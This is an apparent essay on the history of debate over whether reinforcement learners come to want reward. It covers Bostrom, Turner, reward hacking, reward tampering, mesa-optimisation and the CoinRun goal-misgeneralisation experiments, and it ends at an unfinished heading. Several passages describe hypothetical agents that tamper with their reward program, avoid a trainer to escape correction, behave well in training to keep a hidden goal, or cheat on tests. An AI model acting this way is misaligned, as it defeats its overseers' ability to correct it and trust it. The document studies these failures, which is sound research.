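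Bostrom's own example, the backgammon program, does not meet the condition about the agent's model of the world. The program evaluates only the board and has no representation of the software that keeps score. Suppose a bug in that software records a win whenever a player makes a certain odd series of moves. The program could make those moves by chance in training, and would then repeat them because the positions had acquired high values. But it couldn't work out in advance that the bug was worth looking for.

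Bostrom doesn't rule out reinforcement learning altogether. He says a safe AI could use it under the control of a motivation system that isn't organised around maximising reward. But someone would first have to build that motivation system, which would raise the value-loading problem again.

### The endnote and the technical box

In an endnote to this passage, Bostrom comes close to making his critics' point. He notes that Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, defines reinforcement learning by the problem it solves, so any method that solves the problem well counts as reinforcement learning. Bostrom adds that an agent with a very different final goal might also solve the problem, because it might be good at imitating a reward-seeker. Some methods that fit Sutton's definition might therefore not lead to wireheading. Bostrom limits his own discussion to methods where it makes sense to think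 of the agent as having reward as its final goal.

With that restriction, the argument is nearly true by definition, because it amounts to the claim that agents whose goal is reward will have reward as their goal. But Bostrom ends the endnote by saying that the argument applies to "most of the methods actually used in the reinforcement learning community". He gives no evidence for this factual claim, and much of the later dispute is about whether it was true.

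The technical box shows where Bostrom's picture of a reinforcement learner came from. The agent in its formula maximises expected future reward, as AIXI does, and he credits the background to Dewey, Hutter, Legg and others. He says that trainers can physically keep a weak agent away from its reward channel, but that a strong one has an incentive to stop depending on their wishes. He concludes, "Our relationship with a reinforcement learner is therefore fundamentally antagonistic." This is a fair conclusion for the agent in the formula. He then follows Dewey in replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function and making the agent uncertain about which one is correct.

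Bostrom extends the worry to actor–critic systems, in which one module (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) judges them. He describes the actor as trying to minimise the critic's disapproval, which a clever enough actor could do by altering or removing the critic, like a dictator who dissolves parliament. This description mistakes the actor's role in training for a goal that the actor has. In ordinary actor–critic algorithms, the critic's judgements go into the formula that updates the actor, roughly where REINFORCE has the reward minus the baseline. The actor may never receive these judgements, and it has no built-in aim of pleasing the critic.

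The next part of chapter 12 describes a process closer to what his critics think happens. Bostrom suggests that people start life with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire others from experience, including preferences for things their culture rewards. A newly hatched chick comes to want to be near whatever suitable moving object it saw first. Similarly, Harry comes to care about Sally's well-being for its own sake, and would have cared about someone else if they had never met. Bostrom calls this value accretion and treats it as a separate approach from reinforcement learning. He worries that an imperfect artificial version might give an AI final goals that nobody intended. If training with reward can build new goals into a network, that worry applies to reinforcement learning too, and is a better objection to it than the one he made.

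### How much of the book depends on it

The book's main argument for danger doesn't depend on any of this. Chapter 7 defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. Bostrom's examples include AIs that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to survive, keep its current goal, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because all of these help it make more paperclips.

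Bostrom adds the possibility that one AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If such an AI has goals people wouldn't want, its pursuit of resources could be catastrophic. Reward-maximisers are one case among many in this argument, and he could have left them out of chapter 8 without changing its conclusion.

Bostrom's argument that the danger is hard to avoid depends a little more on the passage. He is pessimistic about value loading partly because he finds a problem with each of the available methods. If reinforcement learning can give an AI goals other than reward, he dismissed that method too quickly. But that doesn't make the method safe. A trainer who rewards the robot for binning wrappers might hope that it will learn to want a clean room, but Bostrom could still fairly ask how the trainer would know that it hadn't learned to want wrappers in bins.

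The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the claim of difficulty. *Superintelligence 20* (2015), a later post for the same reading group, quotes his view that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine able to manipulate people would have to solve it anyway. Davis saw no technical difficulty in getting the machine to comply with morality once it understood it. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. Bostrom had already argued in his book that an AI can know what its programmers meant and have no interest in doing it. This reply leaves open what would make an AI interested, a question that a correct account of reinforcement learning would have helped answer.

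The post's summary of reinforcement learning says that a machine tries to maximise its reward signal and might learn our values that way. This description of the machine's aim spread with little sign that it could be disputed. One college assignment, *SCIE300 Reading Assignment 7 (RA7)*, quoted Bostrom's phrase about wireheading as a likely outcome and asked students to explain how the concept applies to a reinforcement agent, without asking them to judge the claim.

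### Turner's charge

Turner made the charge in March 2024 in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction), an essay adapted from a memo for a retreat. Most of the essay is about a different argument, that AI systems will scheme against their developers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Turner uses Bostrom as an example of how mistakes in founding texts can spread.

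Turner quotes the summary table at the end of chapter 12, which gives the argument without its qualifications. According to the table, reinforcement-learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and such a system tends to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent. "To be blunt, this is nonsense," Turner writes. In the most useful modern methods, Turner argues, reward is "a tool used to control the strength of parameter updates". One example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm companies have used to train language models. In PPO, reward in effect sets how strongly the network learns from each action. Turner thinks researchers say by convention that the point of reinforcement learning is to train agents to maximise reward, and that nothing in the equations supports this.

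Turner also says that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. The evidence of the time could hardly settle this stronger claim. A system could behave well in training whether or not it wanted reward, so showing that no existing system wanted it would have been about as hard as showing that one did. Turner does acknowledge some contrary evidence from humans. Our brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care about something closely related to their own reward, which suggests that learning systems can come to care about their training signals.

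To explain the mistake, Turner guesses that control theorists in the 1950s spoke reasonably of minimising cost, that reinforcement-learning researchers had turned this into maximising reward by the 1990s, and that Bostrom repeated the phrase. The book's notes point to a more direct route. Bostrom took his formal model from the literature on AIXI, where the agent does maximise reward, and applied it to the methods engineers were using. Muehlhauser and Helm had done the same two years earlier.

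In the essay, Turner blames early errors of this kind for wasting tens of thousands of hours of research, including thousands that Turner spent on theorems about power-seeking. That is hard to check, and some of Bostrom's readers kept working on reinforcement learning. Everitt and Hutter (2016) cite him on the need to give superintelligent agents robust goals, then design a reinforcement learner that is meant to avoid wireheading. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), they noted that critics often called reinforcement learning inherently unsafe, partly because of wireheading, and proposed remedies.

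### Which algorithms Bostrom meant

Several people who replied to the essay thought that Turner had judged Bostrom by the wrong algorithms. One commenter, tailcalled, pointed out that training a language model on human ratings is very different from reinforcement learning as previously understood, in which a network acts on its own in the world and collects reward from it. In tailcalled's view, Bostrom was not wrong just because his claims about the older kind don't apply to the newer one.

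Someone else asked how Bostrom could be wrong about PPO, which dates only from 2017. A commenter replied that PPO is a fairly small variation on REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Methods in which reward only scales the updates were therefore 22 years old when the book came out. Another commenter objected that Bostrom had specified that he meant methods that learn evaluation functions, and remembered temporal-difference learning, not REINFORCE, as the standard example of reinforcement learning at the time.

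This defence has some merit. A program that picks the move with the highest estimated future reward is closer to Bostrom's description than a network trained with REINFORCE. Another commenter recalled that the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s included DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, which estimates the future reward of each action, and AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves. Many people expected future AI to plan with a model of the world. It was reasonable in 2014 to think about advanced AI with such systems in mind.

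But Bostrom said that his remarks covered most of the methods in use, and he explicitly included actor–critic systems, whose actors usually learn by policy gradients. The defence also doesn't show that the systems it covers have reward as their goal. The backgammon program acts on estimates that came from reward, even where they are wrong. People disagree even about planners. One commenter insisted that a system like AlphaZero, which combines learned evaluations with search, optimises the reward signal and cares about nothing else, and Turner denied it.

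### Optimised for reward and optimal for reward

One commenter agreed that Bostrom was wrong, but for a different reason. The commenter thought Bostrom had confused a policy that training has optimised *for* reward with one that is *optimal* for reward. Training optimises a policy by repeatedly changing it in directions that tend to raise its score, whereas a policy is optimal only if no other policy would score higher. The robot that learned to bin wrappers has been optimised for reward in this sense. A robot that holds the button is at least much closer to optimal, but training may never have produced one.

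The same commenter accepted that an agent that wireheads gets more reward than one that behaves as it did in training, and thought it sometimes useful to reason about the best possible policy. In the commenter's view, the mistake is to assume that training will produce that policy. This reading is charitable to Bostrom because it accepts his claim about optimality and finds an error in only one step. But it doesn't account for everything in chapter 12, where Bostrom also says what the goal *is* for agents that are still learning and whose policies are far from optimal.

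The commenter also explained why people used to make this step. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied ideal agents because they thought that anyone who couldn't reason about those would be badly confused about real ones. Others expected future AI systems to be more like ideal agents than like the weak systems of the day. Both are reasons to study optimal policies, but we can't infer from either what a particular training run will produce. A more capable system is better at getting whatever it wants, so future systems would resemble ideal reward-maximisers only if they wanted reward.

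### What a planner maximises

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that Bostrom was confused about reinforcement learning, but thought that a similar claim was sound. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning plan ahead when they act, and such a system can be said to seek the highest score according to a learned value function or reward model. That function or model need not match the reward the system received in training.

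On Bostrom's assumptions, a clever enough agent will certainly try to wirehead, but on Byrnes's version that depends on whether the agent's learned function gives a high value to plans that tamper with the reward. A robot with the bin-based predictor would not value pressing the button, even if it understood exactly what the button did.

Byrnes thought the consequences for power-seeking were mixed. A learned value function can include ideas that are hard to write into a reward function, such as being helpful or following rules, so the system might want those things for their own sake. But its motives also become harder to predict, and they may extend further into the future than the reward did. The trainer's press rewards only what the robot has just done, but the robot could learn from many presses to value a room that stays clean, which would give it a reason to care about what happens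 next week.

A planner is useful partly because it can find solutions that its developers never thought of. Byrnes worries that a plan may score very well by the system's learned standard because that standard is wrong about an unusual case. For instance, the robot's function might give a very high value to an empty room, since tidy rooms in training had fewer things lying around. A plan to move all the owner's furniture into the street would then score well. This resembles Bostrom's perverse instantiation, except that the goal the AI meets too literally was learned rather than written by a programmer.

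### The prediction about human feedback

In his table, Bostrom concludes that "Reinforcement learning therefore looks unpromising" as a way to load values. By the time Turner wrote, reinforcement learning had become one of the main ways of making language models behave as their developers wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Turner considers these methods the best tools available for aligning AI systems, and says that GPT-4 as we know it would not exist without them. On this account, Bostrom made a false claim and also wrongly predicted that reinforcement learning would be unpromising.

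One reply was that this kind of training should not count, because it steers a language model's existing abilities rather than creating new ones. That might matter in a dispute about which methods will produce superintelligence. But in chapter 12 Bostrom was assessing reinforcement learning as a way to give an AI values, and training with human feedback is a serious attempt at something close to that.

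Bostrom's distinction between weak and strong agents gives him a better defence. He expected reward to work well on a system that couldn't reach its own reward channel, and he expected trouble only once it could. He would have predicted GPT-4's good behaviour, so that behaviour neither refutes nor supports his forecast about much more capable systems. His argument for expecting trouble still needs the premise that the system wants reward, and the success of human feedback doesn't support that premise.

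"Unpromising" was poor research advice. The book was more hopeful about value learning, in which an AI estimates human values from evidence. Training from human feedback borrows part of that idea, since the second model estimates what people prefer. One of the unfinished value-learning proposals that Bostrom describes came from Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training from human feedback, a method that Bostrom's table would have discouraged.

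### How the three claims fare

The definitional claim is true of the agent in Bostrom's formula, but not of reinforcement learning in general. Bostrom could have avoided the mistake, since his endnote distinguishes agents that want reward from agents that merely do well at reinforcement-learning problems. The summary table omits that distinction, and Turner was right to reject the sentence as it appears there.

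Bostrom's claim about optimal policies still holds. Where the environment allows it, a policy that takes control of the reward signal and keeps it will get more reward than one that does the intended task. The critics who accused Bostrom of confusing "optimised" with "optimal" granted this. The argument in Chapter 8 requires only this claim, because Bostrom supposes there that the AI wants reward.

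In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that wireheading was likely in any reinforcement learner that understood its situation well enough, but he assumed the learner would want reward and didn't explain how training would produce that motive. Turner's objection removes the assumption, but training could still produce the motive, because the update rule can strengthen a tendency to act on predicted reward as readily as any other.

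## 2016 to 2021: Separating the reward from the goal a system learns

Between 2016 and 2021, some researchers accepted Bostrom's premise that a reinforcement learner wants reward, and looked for designs that would give it no reason to take control of the reward signal. Others asked whether training produces a system that wants reward at all.

### One name for gaming and tampering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that engineers could study on the machine-learning systems of the day, without first having to argue about superintelligence. One was "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot can shut its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them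 up. If its designers notice that a robot that cleans a lot uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

The robots that make messes and waste bleach leave the reward mechanism alone, so they are gaming their specifications. The robot that shuts its eyes is a borderline case, since it spoils the information its reward depends on. Amodei and colleagues put tampering under the same heading as specification gaming. They pointed out that some physical device has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it. For example, a program that plays a board game might alter the sensor that counts the score. They were particularly concerned about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

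It made sense to discuss both kinds of failure together, because an engineer has to prevent both, but they are very different as evidence about what a system wants. DeepMind (2020) described a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the red block over. Trial and error is enough to explain this, as it is for the living-room robot that tips out the bin. It would be harder to explain a deliberate attack on a score sensor that way. Anyone who heard in 2016 that AI systems were already hacking their rewards could easily have taken this as evidence of the systems' motives, when the known cases were mostly things like exploiting glitches in video games.

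The paper's wording made it easier to confuse the reward with the system's goal. Amodei and colleagues write that a learning system "would like to find any way it can" of exploiting a badly specified reward, and they call its relationship with the reward function adversarial. Bostrom had used the word "antagonistic" in much the same way.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) later gave reward hacking a formal definition that doesn't refer to motives. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The term has since become ambiguous in another way, which a more recent online post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, tries to clear up. People use it both for a model that learned to exploit a flaw in its training reward and for a model that cheats on a task someone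 sets it in a prompt. A model that flatters people because its training reward favoured flattery is reward hacking only in the first sense. Cheating on a user's coding tests is reward hacking in the second sense, but the model's score on those tests isn't a reward, and the cheating may not come from a flawed training reward. For example, sound training might have taught the model to persist, which might lead it to cheat when it can't solve a problem.

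### Agents designed to leave their reward alone

Everitt and Hutter also began with an agent that wants reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, they define a reinforcement-learning agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected reward, so the definitional claim is true of it by construction. Their alternative treats reward as evidence of what people value. They prove that this change alone has no effect, because an agent that learns its values from reward in the obvious way ranks actions exactly as the reward-maximiser does. They therefore add a constraint that makes the agent compare two forecasts before it acts.

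Suppose the living-room robot finds a newspaper on the sofa and thinks its owner is equally likely to value having it in the bin at 1 or at 0. The robot makes two forecasts of its reward, the first from its model of the physical world, including the wires, and the second from its beliefs about the owner's values. If it bins the newspaper, both forecasts give a 50% chance of a 1. If it leaves the newspaper and bridges the wires, the first forecast gives a 100% chance of a 1, but the second gives a 0% chance because the robot believes an untidy room with bridged wires is worth 0 to the owner. The constraint rules out any action for which the forecasts differ. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's calculation then no longer includes the reward and depends only on the state of the world and what the agent currently believes people value. They leave open how a designer could reliably make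 the two forecasts agree when the reward has not been tampered with.

### A causal diagram for the cleaning robot

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to infer an agent's incentives from a diagram that has a node for each relevant variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to reward tampering.

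For the living-room robot, the important nodes are its action, the state of the room afterwards, the program on the trainer's laptop afterwards, and the reward. The program gives 1 for each wrapper in the bin. If the robot can reach the laptop, its action can affect the reward along two paths:

action → room → reward

action → program → reward

An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from its action to its reward. The trainer wants the robot to use the path through the room, but it can also use the path through the program that calculates its reward. Suppose the robot works for four hours and can bin 20 wrappers an hour, or can spend the first hour editing the program so that each wrapper counts as ten. Binning wrappers for all four hours earns 4 × 20 × 1 = 80, while editing first earns 3 × 20 × 10 = 600, so a robot that maximises the reward it will receive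 edits the program.

The second path shows only that the robot might gain from changing the program. It would gain nothing if, for instance, the program already gave the maximum reward whatever the robot did. If the path were missing, the diagram would prove that the robot had nothing to gain. The arrows also have to follow real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that agree on every probability, although only one of each pair shows the agent's incentives correctly.

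Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to have the agent score its plans with the current program. They trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Dewey had also discussed it. The current program gives 80 to four hours of cleaning and 60 to one hour of editing followed by three of cleaning, so the robot spends all four hours cleaning.

This creates a difficulty when the present program is wrong. Suppose the program mistakenly gives 1 for each toy in the bin and nothing for wrappers. The trainer is sitting by the door and will correct the program if the robot comes past. The robot can avoid the trainer by going through the kitchen, which takes an hour. If it foresees the effect of the correction, it expects that passing the trainer would lead to a day of binning wrappers, which the present program scores at 0. Going through the kitchen gives it three hours with the toys, for a score of 60,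 so it avoids the trainer. This is Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its present goal.

The designers could instead make the robot plan as if its present program would direct everything it did later. It would then choose the route past the trainer, scoring it at 80 for four hours of binning toys. The trainer would correct the program, and the robot would spend the day binning wrappers. Everitt and colleagues reach the same results for a grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but its program initially rewards rocks. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best there by changing the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both.

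These results depend on assumptions that a designer could easily miss. One is that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that they call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent. They explicitly set aside the question of whether training a network with reward produces such an agent, and refer readers to a paper that had appeared two months before theirs. Their remedies assume that a designer can choose what the agent uses to score its plans.

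### Risks from Learned Optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) starts by distinguishing things someone has optimised for a purpose from things that themselves optimise. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways of doing so. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a network does this depends on its internal workings, so good performance alone doesn't show that it is an optimiser.

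*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts training as an optimiser because it searches among possible networks, and calls the standard it uses to select them the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, this is usually expected reward. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word used as the opposite of "meta") and its standard the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. Getting the two objectives to match is the *inner alignment* problem, while getting the base objective to match what the programmers want is *outer alignment*. Everitt and colleagues say their work addresses only outer alignment.

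Hubinger and colleagues also use cleaning robots to illustrate how the objectives can differ. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will do well in training, but may later scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will also do well, until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

Sometimes the training data contains enough information, in principle, to distinguish two objectives, but training doesn't use it. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the light rather than the button press. But a system that wants button presses and a system that wants light both press the button as often as they can. Training selects systems by their behavior, so it doesn't favor either one.

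"Risks from Learned Optimization" contains arguments both for and against expecting a system to adopt the training objective as its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect simpler substitutes to come first. A robot that cares about the training objective has to work out how its actions affect dust and how dust affects the objective, while one that cares only about dust can skip the second step. But they think it plausible that long training on varied tasks will eventually force a system to represent the full objective somewhere, and they describe three ways this could happen.

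Training might build the objective into the system's own goal, or the system might learn about the objective as a fact, keep a different goal, and behave well so that training doesn't change that goal. The paper gives the example of an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, in a task where training rewards corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training makes it want A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B on the other three. In the living-room example, the robot would bin wrappers so that the trainer doesn't retrain it to stop liking foil.

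The third possibility is that the system's goal may "point to" what it has learned about the objective, so that it tries to do whatever it believes training favours. This resembles what later researchers called reward-seeking, although Hubinger and colleagues count it as a form of alignment with the base objective. They add that such a system might not do what its programmers intended.

The argument was almost entirely conceptual. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis of which outcome is more likely as speculative. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent goal. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

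### Utility ≠ Reward

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, applied the distinction directly to reward in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an essay based on a talk. The essay argues that it is "not in general true" that a reinforcement learner's policy is optimising for its reward. Its example, which is also in the paper, is an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes where every exit door is red. The agent, with its policy frozen, is then put in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might still find the doors, blunder into walls, or go skilfully to the red objects. The reward used in training was the same in each case, so if we say the agent has one goal when it finds the doors and another when it goes to the red objects, the goal must depend on the policy.

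Mikulik also argues that a policy chooses each action without access to the reward, and that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This goes too far, because Hibbard cared about dogs he couldn't see, and a robot that never receives the 1s and 0s could still predict when the trainer will press the button and act on that prediction. The lack of access shows only that a policy need not pursue reward. Elsewhere Mikulik says more cautiously that it would be premature to conclude that a trained agent is optimising for its reward signal. Mikulik thought nobody yet had good answers about whether such agents have goals, or what those goals are.

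### CoinRun

Two years later, an experiment produced an agent much like the one in the maze example. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train a network to play it. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen, and it trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels over 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

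Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin at random reachable positions. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout. The agent had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the small difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind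 it.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor, the part that chooses moves, had learned to go right. Neither had learned to go for the coin. This fits poorly with Bostrom's picture of a learner that gets ever better at estimating what leads to reward, because after 200 million steps the critic still didn't associate reward with the coin.

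Another of their games tests Bostrom's claim that such learning creates no new final values. An agent collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying. Keys had been a means to reward, and the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer led to any.

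The mistake in CoinRun was fairly easy to prevent. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But this worked because the experimenters knew which two goals to separate. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the agent stopped relying on location.

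The CoinRun experiment shows that a network can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, and keep pursuing it even when this gets it less reward. This is evidence against the definitional claim. It is much weaker evidence about the learned-motive claim, because the agent saw only game screens, which didn't depict a reward signal, a training process or a grader. The agent therefore had no way to form an idea of reward to pursue.

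The experiment also couldn't have detected a wish for reward. It could distinguish running right from pursuing the coin, but getting the coin always meant getting the 10 points. If the agent had chased the coin wherever it lay, the experimenters would have counted that as a success without knowing whether it was pursuing the coin or the points. The agent they trained may not have had a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since a habit of running right needs no internal search. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

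### What a researcher could have believed in 2021

By the end of 2021, published work had given alignment researchers good reason to believe that an agent built to maximise reward would tamper with its reward if it could, and that certain designs would remove this incentive under stated assumptions. They also had good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces such an agent. These beliefs are compatible, but they were hard to state together for anyone who used "reinforcement learner" to mean both the agent in the diagrams and the network in CoinRun.

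A researcher at the time would have had little basis for predicting what a more capable system would want. Hubinger and colleagues had given reasons to expect that it would learn substitutes for reward at first, and that it might later understand exactly what its training rewarded. They couldn't say whether it would then adopt reward as its goal or earn reward while wanting something else. Existing experiments couldn't answer that question either, because nobody had yet run one on a system that knew it was being trained.

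## 2022: The argument that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal

Hubinger, Mikulik and their colleagues had argued that a system trained with reward need not want reward. In July 2022, Turner went further and argued that such a system probably won't want it. *Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that deep reinforcement learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, will produce systems that care mainly about things that accompanied reward in training, such as rubbish being put in bins. During a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, Turner had believed that trained systems would want reward.

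Turner's prediction is narrower than the title. By Turner's definition, a person is a reward optimiser only if they would reliably choose the brain's reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. A system that cared about reward only a little wouldn't count, and Turner expects intelligent systems to place some weak value on reward. In December 2025, Turner pointed out on the website TurnTrout that specification gaming doesn't count against the prediction either, because a system can exploit a flawed test without caring about reward.

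In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The claim never covered AIXI. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but thinks this has no practical bearing on systems that people train.

### The argument step by step

Turner's main argument has six steps:

1. A policy-gradient update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. Reward does nothing else to the network.
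2. Updates build mostly on what the network already computes. Early in training, that concerns the task and not reward.
3. The system therefore comes to care about parts of the task before it comes to care about reward.
4. Once the system understands the reward button, it will see that pressing it would train it to want presses, at the expense of what it wants now. It therefore has a reason not to press.
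5. The theorems that guarantee a policy with the highest possible reward assume that the learner explores in ways no real system could.
6. Wanting reward is therefore not the default result of training, and anyone who predicts it has to explain how it would come about.

Turner illustrates the first three steps with someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely next time. Those thoughts might be that the friends are fun, that the pizza shop is near, or that a slice close to the mouth is ready to bite, and none of them is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and they would have moved a little towards wanting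 reward for its own sake, which Turner calls a path to wireheading. The argument therefore depends on which thoughts are present for training to strengthen.

In the first version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022, he withdrew this as a general description of policy-gradient methods. A very small network shows why it fails. Suppose the robot's logit for binning a wrapper is a weighted sum of two signals. One signal is 1 when the camera shows a wrapper, and its weight is 2. The other is 1 when the network predicts that the trainer is about to press the button, and its weight is 0. The logit for rolling past is always 0. When both signals are 1, the robot bins the wrapper with probability *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or about 88%. If the trainer then presses the button, REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of 0 adds 0.1 × 1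 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012 to each weight. The weight on the predicted press grows as much as the other weight, even though the prediction had no effect on the robot's decision.

Training can therefore strengthen a motive that wasn't yet at work, which weakens step 2. But the network has to contain the prediction somewhere. A robot that starts from random weights and sees only camera images may never predict presses, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders and reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that starting from a language model would change the initial computations, in a way the essay had not analysed.

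Turner's reply to this kind of worry is that accompanying reward isn't enough to make something a goal. If the robot tidies a blue room, blue walls accompany reward as regularly as anything else does, yet nobody expects the robot to end up wanting blue walls. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the trainer's presses depend on what the robot does, while the walls stay blue regardless. Predicting the presses would therefore help the robot choose between actions in a way that predicting the walls' colour doesn't.

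Step 4 supposes that the robot can reason about its own training. A robot that wants wrappers in the bin would realize that pressing the button strengthens its tendency to press it, and that it would bin fewer wrappers if it came to care only about pressing buttons, so it would avoid the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason. Someone who cares about their dogs doesn't want to become a person who cares only about electrical stimulation. A young robot might press the button by accident before it could reason like this, so Turner advises keeping the button away from it until it can.

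This gives the robot a reason to refuse one dramatic act, but it may not protect the robot from gradual change. Each of the trainer's ordinary presses also adjusts the network. Over thousands of presses, the robot could come to care about presses instead of wrappers without ever facing a choice about it. Step 4 also doesn't show that the robot would leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such a system would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values. In that case, the trainer would still lose the button, because the robot wanted to protect its love of tidying.

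The theorems in step 5 are about methods like value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose pressing the button is worth 100, the robot is 20 moves away, and each move multiplies the value by a discount of 0.9. After enough passes through the table, the button is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, from where the robot stands, while a wrapper is worth 1. The best policy therefore ends at the button, whatever the robot has done before. In Turner's version, the prize is a drug on the other side of the world, and value iteration eventually makes the agent travel there to take it.

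Value iteration can do this because it starts from a complete description of the environment. A learner that has to find things out by acting has comparable guarantees only if it tries every action in every situation many times. As Turner says, a real system that did this would soon destroy itself. This is a good objection to inferring from the theorems that training must produce a reward-maximiser, but a learner can still come to want reward without such a guarantee.

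Turner agrees that successful training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but not that this favours systems that want it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for reaching the goal. An agent trained on CoinRun had already learned to pursue the wrong one of several things that correlated with reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic success but produced people who mostly want other things.

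Turner treats people who care about their own reward as the best remaining evidence for the opposing view. In a footnote, Turner imagines offering someone either pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza, and thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. That choice comes uncomfortably close to meeting the essay's own test for a reward optimiser. Turner responds that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, but admits to not knowing how the two are related.

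### Whom Turner was answering

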